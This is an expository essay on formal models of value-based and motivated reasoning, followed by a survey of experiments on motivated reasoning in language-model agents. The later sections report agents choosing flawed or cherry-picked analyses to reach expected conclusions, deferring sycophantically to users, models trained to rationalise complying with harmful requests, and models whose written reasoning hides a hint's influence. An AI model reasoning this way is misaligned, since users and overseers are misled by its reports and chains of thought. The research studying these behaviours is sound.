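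Adam Wyner and Tomasz Zurek propose that an artificial agent's values determine what is in its knowledge base. They have developed this idea in papers since 2022, under the names Value-based Formal Reasoning and Value-based Reasoning Frameworks. Their paper *On Legal Teleological Reasoning* applies it to judges who form different justifications from the same facts and legal rules.

### Values that decide between finished arguments

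Computer scientists had already used values at a later stage of reasoning. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon imagined one person who wants to raise income tax to promote equality and another who opposes the increase because they think enterprise should be rewarded. Each can accept that the other's argument is sound, since they disagree only about which value matters more. In the framework, each argument promotes one value and each audience ranks the values. An attack on an argument succeeds unless the audience ranks that argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

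Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, applied this to a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from Carla's house to save his life. There are four arguments, and each of the last three attacks the one before it:

- A: Hal was justified, because his life was at stake (life).
- B: It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights (property).
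- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights (property).
- D: Nobody should die because he is too poor to pay compensation (life).

Without values, D defeats C, so B defeats A. With values, A survives whether life or property ranks higher. If life ranks higher, D still defeats C, but B can't defeat A. If property ranks higher, D can't defeat C, so C defeats B. People who rank the values differently should therefore agree that Hal was justified.

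Someone might object that Hal put Carla's life at risk, and Hal might reply that she had plenty of insulin. If she did, the objection fails. Bench-Capon therefore ranks facts above every value for every audience, and calls denying them "resorting to wishful thinking".

The framework assumes that both sides agree on which arguments to consider, and the result can depend heavily on that list. Bench-Capon's earlier analysis of the same case used somewhat different arguments. If the list included the objection that Hal had endangered Carla, nobody could accept his defence. Without that objection, people who put life first could accept the defence. Wyner and Zurek's models concern the earlier stage at which an agent selects the material for its arguments.

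### Thresholds and weights

The model uses the importance of each value v in the agent's value profile as a threshold, t(v). A separate weight, w(v, p), records how the agent rates each proposition p on each value. The value filter rejects p if, for any value,

w(v, p) < t(v)

Wyner and colleagues use the name PropBaseClean for the set of propositions that pass the test. The more an agent cares about a value, the higher its threshold for that value and the fewer propositions it admits. In their coffee example, a person who doesn't care much about taste has a low threshold for it and drinks good and bad coffee alike, while a person who cares a lot drinks only good coffee.

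Many propositions have nothing to do with a given value. The agent can give these the weight "?", meaning indeterminate. Any comparison with "?" counts as false, so the proposition can't fall below the threshold and passes the test for that value. The agent therefore admits every proposition that has no bearing on its values and filters only the rest.

In the main worked example, an agent has two values, P and Q, which could be law enforcement and privacy. Its threshold is 2 for P and 1 for Q. (The accompanying prose describes Q as the more demanding value, but the numbers make it P.)

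| Proposition | Weight on P (needs 2) | Weight on Q (needs 1) | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| p3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| p4 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

The agent rejects p1 because of p1's weight on P. Although p1 has a higher weight on Q than p4 does, a good score on one value can't make up for a bad score on another.

This makes the filter severe when there are many values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose work these models draw on, lists ten basic types of value. If 90% of propositions passed on each value, independently of the others, only about 35% would pass on all ten. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict and say they chose it for formal convenience.

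### Actions the filter rules out

Wyner and colleagues built the filter into STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. STRIPS represents the state of the world as the set of propositions that are true in it. Each action needs certain propositions to be true beforehand and makes others true or false. Everything else stays as it was. Suppose p1 and p2 are true at the start, the agent wants p4 to be true, and it has four possible actions:

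| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | p1, p2 | p3 | p1 |
| O2 | p2 | p3 | nothing |
| O3 | p3 | p4 | nothing |
| O4 | p3 | p1, p4 | nothing |

An ordinary planner could use O1 or O2, followed by O3 or O4, which gives four plans. The planner with values excludes any action that makes an unacceptable proposition true. O4 would make p1, an unacceptable proposition, true, so only the two plans that end with O3 remain. A short program that Wyner and colleagues wrote to check their definitions finds the same two plans.

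Using O1 and then O3 is the better plan by the agent's own standards, because it makes p1 false and leaves the agent with p2, p3 and p4. If the agent uses O2 and then O3, p1 is still true at the end. The rule permits this because the agent didn't bring p1 about. Wyner and colleagues also define a stricter rule, under which an action that requires an unacceptable proposition must make it false. This would forbid a version of O1 that left p1 true, but it would still permit O2, which doesn't require p1. They leave the choice between permitted plans to future work.

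They present the model as a form of consequentialism, the view that an action's rightness depends on its consequences. Their agent looks for consequences that are good enough by its own values rather than the best ones.

This planner doesn't deceive itself, because it still represents p1 as true at the start even though p1 fails the filter. If we also filtered its beliefs about the world, it would delete p1 and keep only p2. It could then no longer use O1, which needs p1, and would lose the only plan that removes p1. It would choose O2 and then O3 instead. Afterwards its record would show p2, p3 and p4, as its values require, but p1 would still be true.

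### Conclusions the agent cannot draw

Zurek and Wyner (2022), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, filter the premises and rules from which an agent argues. They define a subjective knowledge base as a set of premises and rules from which only acceptable conclusions follow. Premises that are acceptable individually can therefore still fail the test if they lead to an unacceptable conclusion together.

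Suppose a town council is discussing a factory. One agent might start with a premise and two rules:

- The factory burns coal.
- If the factory burns coal, it is making children ill.
- If the factory is making children ill, the council should close it.

The agent accepts that the factory burns coal and that it is making children ill, but "the council should close the factory" fails its threshold for protecting people's livelihoods. It can't keep all three of the premise that the factory burns coal, the rule linking coal to illness, and the rule linking illness to closure, because together they imply the unacceptable conclusion. The definition doesn't determine which one it should give up. In an abstract example of the same form, Zurek and Wyner have the agent keep the premise and the first rule but not the second. That seems reasonable here, since the second rule is about what the council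 ought to do. But the agent would also satisfy the definition by dropping the first rule, and it would then be ignoring a medical fact to avoid a conclusion it finds unacceptable. This is close to Kunda's idea that people choose rules of inference that suit the conclusion they want.

A second agent, whose filter admits all three propositions, argues that the council should close the factory. The first agent agrees that children are ill but draws no further conclusion. The two agents don't contradict each other, but the first finds the second's argument unacceptable. Zurek and Wyner call this conflict asymmetrical because the second agent can accept everything in the first agent's argument.

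The conflict is symmetrical if each agent's argument includes something that the other rejects. For example, one agent might argue that the police may read suspects' messages, and the other that phone companies may keep their customers anonymous. Both could be true in the same country, but police access might fail the second agent's threshold for privacy, and customer anonymity might fail the first agent's threshold for law enforcement. Bench-Capon's framework cannot represent such a conflict unless someone has already recorded that one argument attacks the other.

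Other agents can see an agent's arguments but not the values behind them. Agents with very different thresholds and weights can admit the same propositions, so an observer can't reliably work out an agent's values from what it says. It is similarly hard to tell Ben from Clara by their final beliefs.

The filter can also leave contradictions in an agent's subjective knowledge base, because two propositions that can't both be true may both be acceptable. Zurek and Wyner require only that each chain of reasoning be consistent. An agent could therefore argue for opposite conclusions on different occasions, much as Kunda thought people could.

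### From refusing a premise to denying it

*Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, by Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, combines the filter with ASPIC+, an established system for building arguments and working out which of them survive attack. In ASPIC+, agents may dispute ordinary premises but not axioms, and they may dispute any rule that isn't strict. The filter applies only to these disputable premises and rules.

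If a premise p fails, the agent deletes it and adds its negation, not-p. This lets the agent argue against others who use p. After deleting p, the agent has nothing that could count against not-p, and Wallner and colleagues prove that it always accepts not-p. Under their definition, it adds not-p even if p was never among the original premises.

One of their examples shows how two agents can accept the same conclusion for different reasons. They give it in letters, which could stand for these propositions:

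- a: A toll will pay for the new bridge.
- b: The government will pay for the new bridge.
- c: The town can't afford the bridge.
- d: The town should build the bridge.

Either a or b implies that c is false, and c implies that d is false. The first agent rejects b, perhaps because it values the town's independence, but accepts d because the toll answers the worry about cost. The second agent rejects a, perhaps because it thinks tolls are unfair, but accepts d because the government's money answers the same worry. Wallner and colleagues count an argument as collectively acceptable if every agent accepts it, and d is the only argument that both agents accept.

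This agreement is fragile because the agents share no answer to the objection that the town can't afford the bridge. If the first agent learned that the toll wouldn't raise enough, it would have to give up the bridge, because it has already denied that the government will pay. Without the filter, it could have fallen back on the government's money. The first agent's only reason for believing that the government won't pay is also that it would prefer not to depend on the government.

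Wallner and colleagues seem to have something milder in mind. In a footnote, they consider the argument that we should kill half of humanity to avoid overpopulation. They say a person can accept the truth of its propositions and its rule, yet reject the argument as illegitimate. The distinction is sensible, but their formal system uses the same negation for "this is false" and "I refuse to argue from this".

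They also recognise a problem with rating negations. Someone who cares about ecology may approve of not flying, but one way of not flying is to take a cruise ship, which is hardly good for ecology. The filter tests only p, so when p fails, not-p enters the knowledge base untested.

The axioms provide some protection. If a designer enters "the government has approved the grant" as an axiom, no agent can filter it out. Wallner and colleagues exempt axioms because nobody can attack an axiom in ASPIC+, so if agents held contradictory ones, the system wouldn't detect the conflict. But the exemption also protects established facts, roughly as Bench-Capon did by ranking facts above values, provided the designer knows which facts are established.

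### Looser filters

A filter that rejects a proposition for failing on a single value is too strict for many decisions. In *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments*, Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon balance the values instead. Their example is Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a woman's hand. Justice Gibson, writing for the majority, inferred that the manufacturer had been negligent. Justice Traynor agreed with the result but thought a manufacturer should be liable even without negligence.

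In the model, a judge decides whether the manufacturer was responsible by multiplying the importance of each value by how far a finding of responsibility would promote or harm it. When negligence is only inferred, that finding scores +2 for the public good, −1 for fairness and −6 for enterprise. The model also includes invented judges, one of whom favours free markets.

| Judge | Importance of public good, fairness and enterprise | Total in favour | Total against | Finds the manufacturer responsible? |
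|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson | 3, 5, 0 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Traynor | 8, 4, 0 | 16 | 4 | Yes |
| Free-market judge | 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 42 | No |

If the manufacturer had clearly not been negligent, the scores would be +4, −3 and −8. Gibson would then have 12 in favour and 15 against, so he would no longer find the manufacturer responsible. Traynor still would, with 32 in favour and 12 against. This matches what the two judges wrote, but Zurek and colleagues chose the numbers with those opinions in mind, so it doesn't test the model. The example does show what balancing adds, because if the finding had to promote every value a judge cared about, fairness would have stopped both Gibson and Traynor from finding the manufacturer responsible.

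Wyner and Zurek's *Satisfaction in Negotiation by Structured Values and Propositions* (2025) also relaxes the filter, by letting agents give up less important values to reach an agreement. It arranges sets of values in a lattice, an ordering that places each set above the smaller sets it contains. An agent with the values P and Q could insist on both, only one, or neither. For the agent in the planning example, giving up Q would make no difference, because all four propositions already pass the filter for Q. To accept p1, it would have to give up P, its more important value. Agents who negotiate this way can agree on propositions while disagreeing about values.

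Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, adapt the filter to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this moral theory, an action is permissible if we can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In their example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another person in the household, perhaps the smoker's partner. Every threshold is 2, and the weights show how much the information matters to each person on each value:

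| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The framework tests each weight separately, so it removes only the partner's privacy. Each remaining reason must then fit the person's situation. The smoker can object to disclosure for privacy reasons, because the information is about the smoker and would go to someone else. The partner can argue for disclosure on grounds of autonomy, because a person who knows more can make better-informed choices. The smoker's autonomy passes the filter but supports neither side, since the smoker wouldn't learn anything. That leaves a reason of weight 3 against disclosure and one of weight 2 in favour, so the assistant keeps the secret.

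If the smoker had consented to disclosure, an exception would have cancelled the privacy argument and the assistant would have told the partner. If both reasons had weighed 3, each would have defeated the other, leaving no verdict. Reasons also do not add up across people, so one person's reason of weight 3 would defeat reasons of weight 2 from any number of people.

In this version, the threshold tests whether a consideration is serious enough to raise, while in Wyner and Zurek's it tests whether a proposition is acceptable. An unwelcome consideration can therefore pass, and it is more likely to pass the more strongly it affects someone. The framework still adds the negation of whatever fails, but this does little harm here because the negation records only that the partner has no serious privacy objection. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend entering non-moral facts, such as who would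 receive the information, as axioms, so that no one's values can filter them out.

They acknowledge that agents could win by exaggerating their weights, but expect that in practice designers will set the weights or a system will infer them from the context. The framework also can't discover a relevant value that nobody has given it. It remains unclear how the strength of an argument corresponds to what a person could reasonably reject.

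### How well the filter models motivated reasoning

Wyner and Zurek offer their work as a formal account of motivated reasoning, so it is fair to compare it with Kunda's. The coffee drinker from earlier knows six worrying facts about caffeine and four reassuring ones. Suppose she values her health, each fact's weight measures how reassuring it is, and the worrying facts all fall below her threshold. The filter leaves her with the four reassuring facts, just as a biased memory search would.

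The ASPIC+ version would then add the negations of the other six, including that she had no palpitations last winter. A woman who has only failed to think of her palpitations may remember them when a doctor asks, but an agent with this knowledge base would tell the doctor that they never happened. EMA's characters can also deny bad news, but they do it by gradually lowering its probability.

If the weights instead measured how useful each fact was for protecting her health, the filter might keep only the worrying ones. Zurek and Wyner leave it to psychology and social science to explain how people assign values to statements. Until someone measures the weights independently, the model can fit almost any selection after the fact, so it predicts very little. A survey could measure the weights by asking people how much they care about certain values and how each statement in a set bears on those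 values. The model would then predict which statements each person would use in an argument.

The filter is also static, as its designers acknowledge. With fixed thresholds and weights, participants in Kunda's trivia experiment would have the same knowledge base whether they expected the man to be their partner or their opponent. A model of this experiment would have to change the weights when the experimenter assigned the roles.

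*CAVA*, by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, describes a method designed for choosing actions that could also help with this. It defines a context as a set of conditions together with changes to the agent's values, options or priorities that take effect when the conditions hold. A more specific context overrides a more general one. The paper's example is a garden sprinkler that normally puts watering the garden above saving water. A context for droughts could make it put saving water first. Similarly, expecting a man as a partner and expecting him as an opponent could be two contexts with different weights.

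Other parts of Kunda's account have no counterpart in the filter. The filter tests every proposition at once, so there is no search that could start in one place, require effort or stop early. It therefore can't represent the effects of time pressure or distraction. It also has no justification constraint, since it admits acceptable propositions and excludes unacceptable ones regardless of the evidence.

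Treating an accuracy goal as another value, with a weight for how well the evidence supports each proposition, can only shrink the set of propositions, because each must pass on every value. It would keep out badly supported claims but never let in an unwelcome truth. The coffee drinker would still have only reassuring facts, though each would be well supported. Ranking accuracy above every other value, as Bench-Capon does with facts, would let the unwelcome truths in. But it would also remove the bias completely wherever the evidence was clear, which does not match Kunda's participants, whose bias was harder to remove.

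A closer model would have to record separately how well the evidence supports a proposition, how welcome the proposition would be given the question at hand, and whether the agent has thought of it yet. The agent's wishes could then affect the order in which it retrieves propositions, while an ordinary standard of evidence would determine whether they justify the conclusion. The agent would not use a proposition it hadn't retrieved, but it would have no reason to assert the negation either. It could also refuse on moral grounds to argue from a proposition and still record that proposition as true.

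The filter does have one practical advantage over a human mind, because a designer with access to an artificial agent's thresholds and weights can list every proposition the filter rejected and the value responsible, while people who reason from a wish can't list what they have left out. For the agent in the planning example, the list has one entry, p1, which the filter rejected because of P.

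## Do language models and AI agents reason this way?

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes its own. Researchers have to infer what it believes, and whether anything biases its reasoning, mostly from what it writes and does, because it has no list of rejected propositions that its designer can read.

It is reasonable to say that such a model has beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a model's answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They concluded that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs.

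It is much less clear whether models want any of those beliefs to be true, and most experiments on "motivated reasoning" in models do not test this. Some researchers measure a model's prior beliefs and test whether it protects them. Others give the model a persona to act out, or train it to behave in one way and then instruct it to behave in another. A model could show a bias in all of these experiments without caring which answer was right, because it might have confirmation bias or just be playing its assigned role well.

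### One dataset, different labels

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Eddie Yang tested four AI agents for protected beliefs. The agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as running code, were GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yang first asked each agent to compare claims about what causes cancer of the pharynx, part of the throat. All four ranked regular alcohol use as the most likely cause and COVID-19 vaccination as the least likely, with an unnamed "exposure X" in between.

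Each agent then analysed 20,000 invented patient records and decided whether an exposure caused this cancer. Yang called the exposure alcohol in some runs, vaccination in others and "exposure X" in the rest, but left the numbers unchanged. In a second task with the same design, the agents looked for fraud in election results that supposedly came from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country. In a third, they judged whether an attack would succeed, with China attacking Taiwan, Turkey attacking Cyprus, or one unnamed state attacking another. Yang made ten versions of each dataset and ran each agent five times on every version under every label, for 1,800 runs in total.

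In the medical data, the exposure caused cancer. Claude, Gemini and GLM usually said so when it was labelled alcohol and usually denied it when it was labelled vaccination. Their rates of saying so differed by 84 percentage points for Claude, 70 for Gemini and 88 for GLM. In the other two tasks, agents also tended towards the conclusions they had thought more likely beforehand. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, because the label affected its yes-or-no answers only in the election task, and only slightly.

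An unbiased Bayesian agent could produce gaps this large. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that alcohol causes this cancer and a 0.1% chance that vaccination does, and the data are 50 times as likely if the exposure causes the cancer as if it doesn't. It should then be 99.8% sure about alcohol but only 5% sure about vaccination. Yang had asked for the agent's "best causal interpretation", so the agent could use what it knew about vaccines.

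Yang therefore examined how the agents worked. The sound analysis adjusted only for patient information from before the exposure, and it showed that the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer. An agent could also adjust for doctor's visits and medicines recorded after the exposure, which made the harm look smaller. This is a mistake because people made ill by the exposure may also visit the doctor more, so comparing only people with similar numbers of visits can hide the harm.

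In a further 600 runs, Yang reversed the trap, so that the exposure was harmless, the sound analysis showed this, and the flawed one could make it look harmful. The table shows the average number of commands each agent ran after first fitting the sound analysis, and how often it gave a flawed analysis as its final answer. Figures for alcohol come first, followed by those for vaccination.

| Agent | Further commands, harmful exposure | Further commands, harmless exposure | Chose flawed analysis, harmful exposure | Chose flawed analysis, harmless exposure |
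|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 / 4.48 | 1.65 / 1.52 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 / 19.24 | 17.56 / 14.24 | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.92 / 4.18 | 3.67 / 3.22 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 / 5.18 | 4.80 / 5.14 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

When the exposure was harmful, all four agents worked longer after finding harm from vaccination than after finding harm from alcohol, though only slightly for GPT. Claude chose a flawed analysis in two-thirds of the vaccination runs. It never used that analysis for vaccination in the reversed data, as it should have if it was following its own theory of what doctor's visits mean for vaccinated people. In the reversed data, Gemini and GLM chose flawed analyses only for alcohol, where such an analysis could now give the answer they expected.

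Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. It is good evidence that the agents' expectations affected which analysis they chose, but weaker evidence that they wanted anything, because a surprising result gives anyone a reason to look for a mistake. An agent whose analysis shows a vaccine causing throat cancer may sincerely conclude that it has left something out, add more variables, and stop when the result looks believable. This is a bad method even if the agent doesn't want a particular result, because a user will read the final estimate as new evidence that the vaccine is safe, when the agent's belief that it is safe helped produce that estimate.

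The choice of analysis also explains only part of the gap in conclusions. Gemini chose a flawed analysis in 8% of vaccination runs, which can account for at most 8 points of its 70-point gap. In the reversed data, Claude never chose a flawed analysis under either label, yet it still blamed alcohol in 24% of runs and vaccination in none. In these cases, the agents seem to have done similar analyses and then interpreted the results in light of their priors, much as a Bayesian would.

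GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a flawed analysis under either of these labels. Yang read its reasoning and found that it often applied a fixed rule whether or not the results agreed with its beliefs. In the reversed data, it still wrongly blamed vaccination in 26% of runs, exposure X in 40% and alcohol in 32%, but those error rates did not follow the order of its priors.

Yang also tested giving the agent less discretion. With the original instructions, GLM concluded that vaccination caused the cancer in 12% of runs. The rate rose to 28% when Yang specified that GLM should estimate the total causal effect, and to 46% when Yang also made it clearer that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. The rate for alcohol stayed at 100% throughout, so the gap fell from 88 points to 54. Clearer instructions left GLM with fewer defensible ways to reach the answer it expected, which resembles Kunda's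 justification constraint. But clearer instructions would also help an agent that had no preferred answer.

### Agents told what to believe

Yang's agents had their own beliefs, whereas Saloni Dash and colleagues assigned models personas with traits such as a political affiliation or a gender. They concluded that models with personas show human-like motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether models would also show it without a persona.

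Pate and colleagues gave ten models the materials from four studies in which people had judged American policies and technologies, such as oil drilling, tax cuts and fracking. The original experimenters had tried to give some participants a directional goal, for example by telling them that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and others an accuracy goal, for example by telling them that they would have to justify their opinions. Pate and colleagues then compared how the models' average answers varied across conditions with how people's had, on a scale from −1 (the opposite order) to 1 (the same order).

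The best match was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on one study, and 19 of the 22 scores were below 0.32. In the other 18 of the 40 possible comparisons, the model had answered too few questions for a fair score. Claude 4.5 Haiku had no usable score on any of the four studies.

These results suggest that models without personas, at least the small and fairly old ones in this experiment, do not imitate human motivated reasoning, but they do not show that the models reason impartially. A reminder of one's party can create a directional goal only in someone who has a party. Where the human results differed by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats because most models lean left, but a model can lean left without being loyal to a party. The test also measured only resemblance to people, so a model with a strong bias of its own could score zero.

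Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave their agents a position to defend. They chose four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question they wrote two personas with opposing views, and assigned each persona to 20 agents running on the same model. They also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, using its best statistical judgement. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, with access to all its earlier results, and then picked one of the 100 to report.

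Agents with opposing personas reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, 42 human research teams had already analysed the same data. The estimates of pro- and anti-immigration researchers differed by 2.8 points of welfare support for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. The agents' gap in the strength of the statistical evidence they reported was nearly nine times the human one. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes, the two sets of agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

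The researchers had logged every analysis, so they could trace the disagreement. In the first round, the two sides got almost the same results. They drifted apart over the next nine rounds, and then each side reported an analysis that suited its persona better than its average analysis in the last round did. Part of the drift came from how agents measured immigration. Analyses that counted new arrivals tended to favour the pro-immigration conclusion, and those that counted all immigrants living in a country tended to favour the other. The odds of counting new arrivals were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

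The agents also interpreted similar results differently. When a simple analysis showed a small negative effect, an anti-immigration agent accepted it, while a pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. That adjustment tended to make conclusions more negative, so the agent seems to have been trying to avoid the negative result without knowing which choices would change it.

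A separate AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40, although the experts often disagreed. All the results above come from reports that passed the AI review. The agents were like the coffee drinker who remembers only reassuring facts, since an observer who checked each step of the chosen analysis would not see the 99 others the agent had left out.

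The more analyses an agent can choose from, the further it can shift its result. Suppose the estimates from equally defensible analyses follow a bell curve. An agent that runs one analysis will, on average, get an estimate in the middle. If it runs ten and reports the highest, its estimate will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the middle, and if it runs 100, about 2.5. The real shift is smaller because analyses of a single dataset resemble one another. Still, one of these agents ran 100 analyses in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

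Human researchers seem to select at least as strongly as the agents. Miao and colleagues compared the human teams' results with the agents' 4,392 approved analyses of the immigration data. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant results.

### Why the results differ

An assigned persona gives an agent a belief, but the agent may also infer from it what sort of report the user expects. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, help to separate the effect of an expectation from that of a goal. They told some agents that a hypothesis was plausible, others that it was implausible, a third group to look for analyses that supported it, and a fourth to do so even more aggressively. Across nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, calling the hypothesis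 plausible instead of implausible only modestly changed how often agents supported it. The difference between the most sceptical agents and those told to seek support most aggressively was much larger, at 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset.

So a goal changed the agents' conclusions far more than an expectation did. But the goal came from an instruction, so the agents may simply have been obedient, like lawyers arguing a client's case. The instruction also led to worse work. An AI auditor rejected more than half the runs by agents told to seek support, compared with a little over a fifth of the others.

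A stated belief strongly affected Miao's agents but had little effect on Bertran's, which is puzzling. Greater freedom of method does not obviously explain the difference. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Miao and colleagues gave their agents a more prescribed set of options, with examples that varied along seven fixed dimensions, while Bertran and colleagues gave more generic instructions to try different ideas. Bertran's agents did have to estimate a quantity fixed in advance, but Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they imposed the same restriction.

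A more likely reason is that Miao's agents had to produce 100 results before choosing one. Their personas made almost no difference in the first round, so an experiment that stopped there would have found very little effect. Miao and colleagues also described the agent as a person with a view, whereas Bertran and colleagues only described the hypothesis. The two teams also used different models. Neither experiment can show which of these differences mattered.

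The same reasoning helps to explain Pate's result. Those models just read a page of material and gave a number, with no position to defend and nothing to search. Yang's agents also had no persona, but they had strong beliefs about vaccines and alcohol and could run any number of analyses. On this evidence, an agent's conclusions depend most on its beliefs when it strongly expects a particular result and can choose which results to report.

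### Agents that look things up

A wrong expectation can also mislead an agent that only has to find a fact. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had models answer questions about invented people and events by searching small collections of documents. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows how many percentage points this took off the agent's accuracy, its chance of finding a document that supported the right answer, and its chance of opening one. Negative numbers are slight increases.

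| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in finding contrary evidence | Fall in opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The models went wrong at different points. GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to find the contrary documents. Qwen3-Next usually found them but often didn't open them. GLM-5 opened them about as often as before and still gave more wrong answers. Xiao and Yu detected no harm to Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

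GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent of Yang's agents but one of the most easily misled here, so a model that resists bias in one task may not resist it in another. The cause may simply be how the agents searched. A related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tended to repeat the suggested name in its searches, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words. Luna would therefore have found more documents about the wrong person even if it had no preference between the answers.

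Getting agents to look at contrary evidence did not reliably make them more accurate. When Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, GLM-5's accuracy rose 30.1 points, though it opened contrary documents hardly more often than before. MiniMax opened them 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell 10.5 points.

These agents may have been deferring to the user, a tendency called sycophancy, which *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes as "favoring stated positions over truth". When agents stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent than when the user supplied one. This would be odd if the agents were mainly protecting their own beliefs. But their hypotheses also differed from the user's in content and in how often they were right, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who supplied the hypothesis.

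Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments bears more directly on motives. People sometimes persist with a failing plan because they want to justify having chosen it. The experiment gave agents a record of ten steps of fruitless searching and measured how often they then changed strategy. Eight of the nine models changed strategy less often after this record than after an equally long record of neutral searches. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu described the same fruitless work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and this made no detectable difference for any model. An agent that wanted to justify its own choice should have persisted longer when the work was described as its own. This result is some evidence against a self-justifying motive, though a line of text may be too little to make an agent treat work as its own.

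### Reasons for an answer already chosen

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have asked whether a model uses this text to reach its answer or to justify one it has already reached.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to give copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, a reason to defend particular answers. They trained one copy to comply with harmful requests, and others to each recommend one kind of option, which was either safe, risky, an immediate payoff or a larger delayed one. They then gave each copy written principles that required the opposite and had it reason through them before answering.

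Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and they increasingly wrote arguments that twisted the principles or played down the harm. One model was required to favour long-term value but chose the immediate payoff, writing that it might not need the delayed one in a year. Another concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and lead them to fight racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One author independently rated 50 examples, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the model's.

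The original model's prior beliefs can't explain this pattern, because copies of the same model found excuses for the safe option when trained towards safety and for the risky option when trained towards risk. This is close to randomly assigning a directional goal. But instead of a goal, the models may have learned a belief from the reward, for example that risky options usually turn out better, or just a habit of recommending those options.

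The main experiments also encouraged the models to make excuses, because in most settings Howe and Carroll asked them to say what they thought the right answer was before considering the principles. The models obeyed more when given stricter instructions, but in most settings they still became less obedient with training. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once.

Motivated reasoning is different from unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought is faithful if it records how the model actually reached its answer. If a model reaches its answer through distorted steps and writes them all down, its reasoning is both faithful and motivated. The model is like Kunda's student, who honestly reports the reasons she found but doesn't notice how she came to find them. So a supervisor who reads a convincing chain of thought can't be sure that the model has followed its instructions.

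In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether they could predict motivated reasoning before it began. They asked three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one answer. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer inserted as if the model had already given it, or a label in the question's formatting. They counted reasoning as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer. For the expert and formatting hints, they left out cases where the model's reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert".

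They then trained probes, programs that make predictions from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer, with an AUC of 65% to 82% depending on the model, the questions and the hint. The AUC is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen case where the model switches higher than a randomly chosen case where it doesn't, so guessing would score 50%.

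A related test used a probe to identify the hinted answer at different points in a model's reasoning. When one model, Qwen-3-8B, answered general knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to near the chance level of 25% in the middle, then rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even though it never mentions the hint.

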